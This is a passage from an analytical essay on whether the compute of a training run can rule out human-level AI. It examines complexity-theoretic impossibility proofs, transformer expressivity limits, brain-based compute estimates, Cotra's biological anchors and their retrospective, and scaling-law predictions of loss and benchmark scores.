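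where the margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method doesn't even have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

They prove that it is intractable by comparing it with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the examples are n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program gets every label right or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves NP-hard problems, although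 nobody has proved it.

Now suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. One could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and let M learn from the examples.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If the best program does better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

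If a perfect program exists, at least one of M's attempts will probably find a program that beats chance, because that is what solving AI-by-Learning means. If no program beats chance, M can't find one. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M can't exist, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

They argue that the theorem gives a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI in the real world. Real engineers have noisy, incomplete data and aim to do much more than slightly beat chance, so their problem should be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's. On this view, AI systems built in the next few decades can be no more than "decoys" that seem human-like until someone tests them carefully. Building the mind one piece at a time wouldn't help, because quickly building and assembling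 the pieces would be a fast way of building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

If this were right, it would be a very strong version of premise 2, because it would cover every learning method and R would be larger than any budget for a long time.

### Guerzhoy's objections

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Their appendix also requires the learning method to work for any distribution.

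The difference matters in the first step of the procedure above, where M receives examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples need not resemble human behaviour. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on them, just as a person who is good at learning languages may be unable to learn anything from encrypted text. Such a method would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem as first described but not Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

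Guerzhoy supports this with an example. The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human, so one could replace that behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and test image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to label ImageNet photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The same proof would also show that an even simpler task is intractable, which is learning whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below the middle of the scale. A program can do this by averaging the brightness values and comparing the result with a cutoff.

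The objection also undermines the claim that the result is a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's by giving her perfect data and a low bar. But they also make it harder by requiring her method to work for every distribution, not just the one the engineer faces. Her task may therefore be harder overall, so its difficulty doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of the engineer's.

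One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases. People can follow almost any algorithm with a pen and paper, including a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output. If the training data include enough people doing this, some of the behaviour may be as hard to learn as anything in Perfect-vs-Chance.

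Guerzhoy replies that people who work with pen and paper write down intermediate steps, and that learning becomes easier if the data include them. Guerzhoy also argues that someone has already published computer code for most of the complicated algorithms people follow, and that this code may also be in the data. One can still make a task unlearnable by hiding necessary information, for instance by asking a program to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message. But failing at this is little evidence of a lack of intelligence, since no person could do it without the key either. Anyone who wants to repair the proof would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important.

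A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into learning methods. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method beats the others on average across all possible problems, but a method can do much better on problems that match its assumptions. Convolutional neural networks, for example, test every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which suits photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find equally suitable assumptions for general intelligence, but nobody has proved that they don't exist.

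These objections seem decisive against the theorem as a lower bound for human-like AI. They don't show that such AI is possible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that they do. According to Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the proof does show that, under standard assumptions, some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently from examples. Computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s.

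*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in Current Directions in Psychological Science, nevertheless repeats the original claim that reaching human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, and adds that the sun will die out before anyone manages it. It infers that no existing AI system can have the general abilities of a human, because engineers built each one in years at most. The article doesn't answer the objection that human behaviour differs from arbitrary distributions, and without an answer its inference doesn't follow from the theorem.

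### Worst cases and typical cases

The dispute depends on a distinction that applies to most hardness results, between how hard a problem is in the worst case and how hard its particular cases are. A problem in computer science is usually a family of cases, and a worst-case result shows that no fast algorithm solves all of them. It does not establish how hard any particular case is, or how hard most of the cases that come up in practice are.

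The standard example is satisfiability. Each case is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and the task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. But if every condition mentions at most two variables, a simple algorithm solves it quickly even for millions of variables. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia Theorem to a claim that one particular list is hard to satisfy because satisfiability is hard in general, when supporting that claim would require examining the list.

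The same mistake can arise with results about random cases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained on his blog about François Chollet's article *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which relied on a no-free-lunch theorem. Aaronson explains that the theorem shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, a result he regards as trivial. The problems people want to solve usually have patterns that a clever method can exploit, which random instances lack.

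An argument that rules out general intelligence has to prove that enough of the tasks in its threshold T are hard. If T requires success on 80% of tasks, a proof that one task in a million is impossible to learn wouldn't show that a system falls below T. The proof would have to show that any method within the compute budget would fail on more than a fifth of the tasks.

### Growth rates without numbers

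Even a perfect proof of intractability wouldn't distinguish a small training run from a large one, because such proofs are asymptotic. They describe how the required compute grows as the problem size n becomes very large, without giving the amount required at any particular n.

Suppose that learning to handle situations of n bits takes 2^(n/50) operations. The problem is intractable because this growth is exponential, yet it takes only about a million operations at n = 1,000 and about 10^30 at n = 5,000. If it instead took n^10 operations, the growth would be polynomial and the problem tractable, but n = 1,000 would already require 10^30 operations. To find out whether a run of 10^26 FLOP is too small, one therefore needs both the exact formula for the number of operations and the value of n that corresponds to human-level situations. Van Rooij and colleagues provide neither, and they don't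 need to for their purpose, which is to refute the claim that general intelligence is inevitable and close.

A regulator has to compare compute budgets, and the AI-by-Learning theorem doesn't help with that. If AI-by-Learning were out of reach at human scale, runs of 10^20 and 10^30 FLOP would both be harmless, and there would be no reason to limit either. If the theorem doesn't apply, it gives no reason to consider the smaller run safe.

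The lack of numbers also weakens an argument on the other side. Guerzhoy points out that the Earth is a physical system that has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either an extremely unlikely event took place, or P = NP, which would mean that problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. But people have minds of a fixed size, and even if the computation needed to produce a mind grows exponentially with its size, it may still be feasible at that size for a whole planet over billions of years. The existence of people therefore doesn't show that a company could do the same computation.

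### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Another group of theorems concerns the transformer, the kind of neural network on which almost all current language models are based. A transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and then outputs one token. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time. This makes transformers fast to train, but it limits how many steps they can perform one after another before answering.

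In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal compare transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. They prove that if the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything the transformer computes in a single pass. So if a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is true, such a transformer can't solve systems of linear equations of every size in a single pass, although ordinary programs solve them easily.

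Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka reach a similar conclusion in *Hallucination Stations* (2025) by counting steps. A pass over N tokens takes on the order of N^2 × d steps, where d is the width of the network. With 1,000 tokens and a width of 4,000, that is 4 billion steps. If a task needs a trillion steps by any method, the model can't perform it in that pass, and any answer it gives is unreliable. They add that a model also can't reliably check another system's answer if the check takes too many steps.

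The limits loosen considerably if the model writes out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can use its own text as working memory. With a hundred layers and 10,000 written tokens, it can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain is small if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Sikka and Sikka object that each step is still limited and that models write far fewer tokens than many hard tasks require. This objection is fair for a model with a fixed allowance of tokens, but a user who pays for more tokens can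 raise the allowance.

A more basic problem for premise 2 is that these theorems can't show that a training run is too small. They describe what a transformer of a given shape could compute with the best possible parameters, however those parameters were found. Training for longer doesn't add layers, so the same limits hold after 10^20 FLOP and after 10^30. The theorems also apply to only one design, which developers can change.

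Guerzhoy separates claims that a model can't represent a solution from claims that it can't learn the solution from a feasible amount of data. He finds that many sceptical arguments about language models are about learning, even though they sound like claims about representation. Large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so the question is usually whether training will find the right one. In an exclusion argument, the question is whether training will find it within a limited number of operations.

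### What a theorem would need

To rule out a particular run, someone might prove that no training method that uses fewer than 10^28 FLOP, on data that exist today, produces a model that completes 80% of the tasks in a certain collection, even if the model may use 10^18 FLOP on each task. The theorem would rule out the planned run if it used fewer than 10^28 FLOP on such data.

Proving such a lower bound would require a mathematical description of the tasks. Guerzhoy regards this as a basic obstacle, since nobody can prove anything about human-like behaviour without defining it rigorously. A list of test questions with sealed answers is precise enough for an exam but not for a theorem, because a program that simply contained the right answers would pass, and writing them down takes almost no computation. The theorem would have to exclude such programs, probably by assuming that the tasks come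 from a distribution and that the developer hasn't seen the ones in the test. The mathematician would then need to know enough about that distribution to show that no shortcut exists.

Even for exactly defined problems, known techniques prove only lower bounds far below such numbers. Researchers measure how much computation a problem needs by the number of gates in the smallest circuit of two-input logic gates that can solve it. In 2022, Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved that a certain explicitly defined function needs at least about 3.1 gates per bit of input, a record for such functions. At that rate, a bound of 10^28 gates would require an input of about 3 × 10^27 bits. GPT-3's training text, at 16 bits per token, came to about 5 × 10^12 bits.

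Some lower bounds on training are easy to prove, but they are tiny. Suppose the professions in the threshold require 10^10 bits of knowledge that a model can get only from its training data. Training must at least read those bits, which takes up to about 10^10 operations. A modern chip performs that many in a small fraction of a second, so the bound doesn't rule out any realistic training run.

Cryptographers make confident claims about what a given amount of computation can't achieve. Finding a random 128-bit key by trying every possibility takes up to 2^128 attempts, or about 3 × 10^38, so an attacker limited to 10^28 attempts has almost no chance. This holds for typical keys as well as the worst case. Nobody has proved that a well-designed cipher has no shortcut, so the confidence comes from decades of failed attempts by experts to find one. But cryptographers design ciphers to have no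 exploitable patterns, whereas human work is full of patterns, and a person can learn a profession in a few years.

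## Estimates from the brain and from past training runs

No theorem gives a value for R, so using premise 2 requires evidence about how much computation general intelligence takes. One source is the human brain, the only system that everyone accepts as generally intelligent. The other is the record of AI models already trained. The brain limits how high R can be, while past training runs give some reason to think that R isn't very low for the methods they used.

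### How fast the brain computes

A figure in FLOP/s for the brain means the speed of a computer that could do the same work, since the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early estimate in 1988, which Yudkowsky (2021) retells in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its computations in more detail than those of any other part of the brain. He estimated the computing speed needed to match the retina, then scaled it up to the whole brain and got 10^13 operations a second.

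Joe Carlsmith made a broader estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In one method, he estimated how many signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software.

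Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for a lower figure. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is ample to run a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, after a few years of work on making it efficient. He estimates that the brain sends 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second, and he thinks a chip could do the same job without copying each cell. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor as it adds two numbers takes far more computation than adding them directly. Byrnes also suspects that the cerebellum, which contains about half of the brain's neurons, exists largely to compensate for how slowly nerves carry signals, a problem that chips don't have. A single high-end gaming graphics card performed about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s when he wrote, and he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer would be enough.

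Critics argue that this figure is too low because synapses change in complicated ways as the brain learns. Simulating those changes might take a thousand FLOP per synapse per second, which would bring the total to 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes's estimate is explicitly for running a finished system, so this objection matters more for anyone deriving a training figure from it.

### A lifetime of computation

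To get from a speed to a total, multiply by the time a person takes to grow up and learn. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^14 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^23 FLOP

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the higher speed and gets 10^24 FLOP for the years from infancy to peak productivity. GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, falls inside this range. The largest runs of 2025 and 2026 probably used 100 to 10,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime.

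The lifetime figure is an upper bound, like Ana's five-hour drive. Brains become generally intelligent with 10^23 to 10^24 operations, given what evolution supplied at the start, so at least one method needs no more than that. A correct lower bound that covers every possible method therefore can't be above 10^24. Nobody who allows for every method can rule out general intelligence in a run of 10^25 FLOP from its size alone. Even a cap of 10^24 FLOP, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, permits runs that use as many operations as the lifetime figure.

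The figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's speed. At Moravec's 10^13 operations a second, a lifetime of computation comes to 10^22 operations, and at the top of Carlsmith's range it comes to 10^26. Even the higher total is no larger than the compute used in the biggest recent training runs.

The brain sets no lower bound on the compute that general intelligence needs, so it can't show that a small run is safe. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* draws a contrast with nuclear engineering, where specialists can calculate which arrangements of uranium are safe from a runaway chain reaction. No such field exists for computers. According to the essay, a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly too weak to become an AGI, one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers is almost certainly strong enough, and the open question is where between them the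 safe limit lies. Byrnes doubts that an Intel 286, a chip from 1982, could run a human-level system, because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory and a capable person probably knows more than fits in that. This limit is very low, and it applies to running a system rather than training one.

### Whether evolution's computation counts

One objection to the lifetime figure is that a child doesn't start from nothing. Babies may already have some grasp of faces, language and how objects move, and the brain that learns the rest took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. If the total should include evolution, the figure is far too low.

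Cotra estimates how much work it was. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. She takes the typical ancestor to have been something like a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumes about 10^21 such animals alive at any time. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP every second, and

10^16 s × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

If this were the compute requirement, a run of 10^27 FLOP would be a hundred trillion times too small.

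But the calculation combines the compute used to find a training method with the compute used to train with it, and Premise 2 concerns only the latter. GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't include the decades of research that led to the transformer, and the lifetime figure leaves out evolution for the same reason. The genetic information each child inherits is also small, about 750 megabytes, which a computer can copy in seconds. A developer who somehow had an equally good starting design would need only the lifetime compute.

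Cotra's own comparison is strong evidence that engineers could find such a design without repeating evolution's search. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached a professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Evolution used that much in less than a second. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar would be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Evolution was also wasteful in ways that an engineer could avoid. The number of animals depended on how many a habitat could feed, not on how many the search needed, and a well-adapted animal could easily die by bad luck. So 10^41 FLOP is another upper bound, this time on the compute needed for a blind search.

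The reply is right about today's methods, though. Developers usually start training from random parameters, because they don't know how to write down what the genome provides. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading and AlphaStar on ten thousand lifetimes of play, and neither came close to a person's range of abilities. Known methods may therefore require far more than 10^24 FLOP, even though the best possible method doesn't.

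### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to roughly 30%. This threshold differs from general intelligence but is similarly high. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, using several quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors.

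| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Probability she gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these are too low. The lifetime anchor is a thousand times larger than the lifetime calculation, mainly because models need much more data than people do. She also cites a rough comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the artificial version usually cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times more to make.

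The neural-network anchors start from a model that uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The total is

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the FLOP per second of experience, D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters, and H is the horizon, the seconds of experience that one example takes. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately whether it was right, so its horizon is very short. A model that learns to run a company might have to wait years for the result. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range, about 3 × 10^13 examples would give 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or 10^31 FLOP. She was unsure whether the horizon would be seconds or years, and this is most of the difference between 10^31 and 10^38.

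The genome anchor uses the same speed and a horizon of one to 32 years, but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network this compact. She thought the figure more plausible as a guess at how much of the training must involve long horizons.

Together, her estimates are a judgement about R for the methods of 2020, which is the right quantity for an exclusion argument. The biology only gives amounts of compute that might be enough. Her belief that less would not be enough rests mostly on experience with machine learning.

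### Does the brain tell us anything about a different design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks the whole approach is worthless for forecasting, because when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Only the first of these can be read off a graph. For example, he says supercomputers reached 10^13 operations a second in 2008, almost exactly when Moravec had predicted, but nobody knew how to make one intelligent.

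*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes the point with an analogy to energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation just as differently. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which limits how many operations a given amount of energy can support, but not how many operations intelligence needs.

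He also gives reasons to expect that a good design could need less compute than the brain uses. Most neurons can't fire more than about 200 times a second, so a moment of perception can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of operations at once, which can be wasteful. For example, to find a word in a sorted list of a million, a computer can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the word, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A system with time for only one step would have to make a million comparisons at once.

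Supporters of the anchors replied that they treat Cotra's figures as soft upper bounds, and that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim they hadn't made. They argued that once one expensive route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will take either that route or a cheaper one, so a new paradigm would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and objected that the figures are upper bounds only if the expensive route works. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Language models have since improved well beyond that level, but nobody has trained one with 10^31 FLOP to see whether that is enough for transformative AI.

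His objection to the upper bound applies to the neural-network anchors but not to the lifetime calculation, because brains do produce general intelligence. Vanessa Kosoy gives the same kind of bound in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, arguing that if people can find algorithms as good as evolution's, they will match the brain with the same amount of computation or less. For R over all possible methods, the bound holds whether or not people can find those algorithms.

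Yudkowsky's argument does rule out using the brain to show that a training run is safe. Calling a run safe because it uses a tenth of the compute of a human lifetime assumes that no design is ten times more efficient than the brain. Nothing in the biology supports that assumption, and it is probably false if Yudkowsky is right about sequential steps.

### The argument from precedent

We can use past training runs as evidence without comparing brains with chips. Suppose a university plans to train an ordinary transformer on public text with 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI used three times as much for GPT-3 in 2020, and developers have trained many larger models since. No model of GPT-3's size trained this way has come near the abilities of a skilled adult, so it would be very surprising if the university's model did.

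Cotra turned this reasoning into numbers, which she called an update against low-end FLOP levels. AlphaStar cost roughly a million dollars to train, and several companies could have spent far more. If AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP or somewhat more were enough for transformative AI, she would have expected one of them to have built it already, or at least to have built models with a massive economic effect. She therefore reduced the probability that each anchor gave to low amounts of compute. She set it to zero below 10^23 FLOP, left it unchanged above 10^27, and in between multiplied it by a factor that rises evenly with the exponent:

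w = (log10 C − 23) / 4

Here C is the amount of compute. The factor is a quarter at 10^24 FLOP, a half at 10^25 and three quarters at 10^26. She then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

For example, suppose someone considers it equally likely that R is 10^22, 10^24, 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. Multiplying each 25% by its factor gives 0%, 6.25%, 18.75% and 25%, which add up to 50%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities are 0%, 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough has fallen from 50% to 12.5%.

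In Cotra's own estimates, the update removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% from the others, which already had little probability at such low levels of compute.

These conclusions assume that methods stay the same. A hundred runs with one method show what that method does, and the hundredth failure adds very little to the first ten. Cotra's distribution is explicitly for the architectures and algorithms of 2020. She expected the distributions for later years to put more probability on low amounts of compute, possibly even on amounts below the 10^23 FLOP that she had ruled out. If the university instead plans to spend its 10^23 FLOP on a new learning algorithm modelled on how infants learn, past failures are almost no evidence that the run will fall short of general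 intelligence, and the lifetime calculation is a reason to take the possibility of success seriously.

The precedents also have to be attempts at something comparable. AlphaStar only played StarCraft, so its lack of general intelligence doesn't show that its compute was too small for a general system. GPT-3 is a better precedent because it trained on text about almost everything. Cotra's economic argument also counts as evidence the runs that companies could have afforded but didn't carry out, on the assumption that they would have recognised the opportunity. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that companies couldn't have used a method nobody had invented, however much they spent.

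People also have to agree that the earlier models fell short of AGI, so anyone who thinks GPT-6 Astra reached it has to rely on older models such as GPT-3.

Past training runs provide the strongest practical argument for ruling out general intelligence in small runs with known methods, because the evidence comes from the same class of methods as the planned run. A larger run with the same recipe normally does at least as well as a smaller one, so if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP fell short, that is evidence that every similar run with less compute would too. The argument weakens as a planned run approaches the size of the largest one so far, and a run larger than any before it has no precedent.

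### How the forecast turned out

Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by combining her compute estimates with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. *Biological Anchors*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 article on the same blog, calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and discusses which input was wrong.

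Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would make each FLOP about 30% more productive every year, but according to the retrospective the real figure was 200%, a threefold gain. Her projections of spending and chip prices were close, but she did not account for developers also training for longer. The retrospective's figures come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with data from the research group Epoch. Effective compute, the product of raw FLOP and algorithmic efficiency, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Over five years, that compounds to a difference of about 230 times. With the corrected inputs, the later model's date for AGI moves to around 2030.

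Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition and assumed slower progress than it found. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the study measured progress on an easy task where researchers had already found the simplest improvements, and that gains on the hardest tasks come much faster.

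The anchors themselves mattered less. According to the retrospective, the short-horizon anchor has been refuted, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and a horizon of years is more than AGI will need. But dropping every anchor except the one with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. The FLOP figures remain untested, because nobody has yet trained a model that everyone accepts as transformative and counted the FLOP used to train it.

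The error is more serious for an exclusion argument than for a forecast, because it lowers R. Suppose the requirement was 10^31 FLOP in 2020. If methods improve by 30% a year, the requirement six years later is about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and a run of 10^27 FLOP is too small by a factor of about 2,000. If they improve threefold a year, the requirement is about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, and the same run is too small by a factor of only 14.

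## Predicting a run's ceiling with scaling laws

Brains and past training runs are evidence about how much compute general intelligence requires. A developer can instead predict how capable the planned model will be. If the model will complete at most 50% of a set of tasks, and threshold T requires 80%, the model will be below T when the run ends. Premises 2 and 3 support this same conclusion, so the prediction can replace them. Premise 4, about what happens after training, still needs separate support.

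Such a prediction concerns one training method, so the developer doesn't have to show that nobody could do better with the same compute. The prediction is therefore easier to defend than a lower bound on R, but it doesn't apply to a run of the same size that uses another method.

The tools for this are scaling laws, which predict loss, a model's average prediction error, quite well. They are much less reliable for abilities.

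### From compute to loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 10%, the loss is 2.3. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text that its developers kept out of the training data.

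The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would still have, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having limited data. The constants E, A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to the trained models.

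A run's compute is about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. A prediction of the most a compute budget can achieve should therefore assume the best split between size and data.

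Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found a mistake in the original fit and re-estimated the constants:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. At that point, shifting a little compute between model size and data does not lower the loss. Solving for two budgets gives the following values.

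| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.880 |

A hundred times as much compute lowers the loss by only 0.08, or 4%. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.1% to 15.3%.

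The same improvement looks much bigger by other measures. The part of the loss that training can remove, L − E, falls by more than half, from 0.143 to 0.063. The larger model's advantage in loss also adds up to about 80 over a thousand tokens, so it gives the actual text a probability e^80 times higher than the smaller model does, a factor of more than 10^34. The formula doesn't show which of these measures best reflects the difference in ability.

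### How far to trust the loss formula

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 data points from the colours in a published chart. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways. The third estimate, which used the formula above, disagreed with the other two because a setting made the fitting program stop too early. The program's error ranges were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

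This mistake changes a predicted ceiling considerably. With the original constants, the lowest loss that a run of 10^26 FLOP can reach is about 1.795, compared with 1.880 with the corrected ones. That difference is slightly larger than the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute. Under the corrected formula, no run could reach 1.795, because it is below the formula's E.

The advice on how to divide compute has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the original results depend on details of the method and found the advice robust. But the advice can be right even if the predicted loss is wrong.

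A prediction for 10^26 FLOP also goes far beyond the data. Training a model with 16 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the planned run would use at least two thousand times more compute than nearly every run used for the fit. The estimate of the floor, E, has a standard error of 0.03, about half of the 0.063 gap between E and the predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP.

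### The GPT-4 predictions

The most famous success of this kind is from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. Its researchers trained smaller models in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

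where C is the compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative. They made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from it, and it was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs. The test, HumanEval, measures how often a model's program solves the problem. OpenAI based the prediction on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, falls as a power of compute. For example, if this average falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5, the typical pass rate rises from 14% to 37% and then to 61%.

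OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The omission matters for ruling out general intelligence. The method needs a pass rate above zero for each of the smaller models, and OpenAI couldn't estimate very low pass rates, so it restricted the formula to problems that every model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. But ruling out general intelligence involves tasks that small models can't do at all, and the HumanEval result doesn't show that anyone can predict performance on those.

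OpenAI also reported a task where extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and must judge whether it was worth taking. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50. The bet loses $85 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the player wins. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model first sees solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. It may learn to judge a bet by its result, and then fail when a bad bet wins.

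Earlier models got worse at this task as they grew. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it did better. This is the dangerous kind of error for a safety argument because it underestimates the new model's capability.

### From loss to task scores

Researchers have several ways to predict scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A common one takes two steps. They first predict a model's loss on the benchmark's own questions and answers from its size and training data, then convert that loss to a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual conversion, which in slightly different letters is

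score = g + h × σ(s × (L − m))

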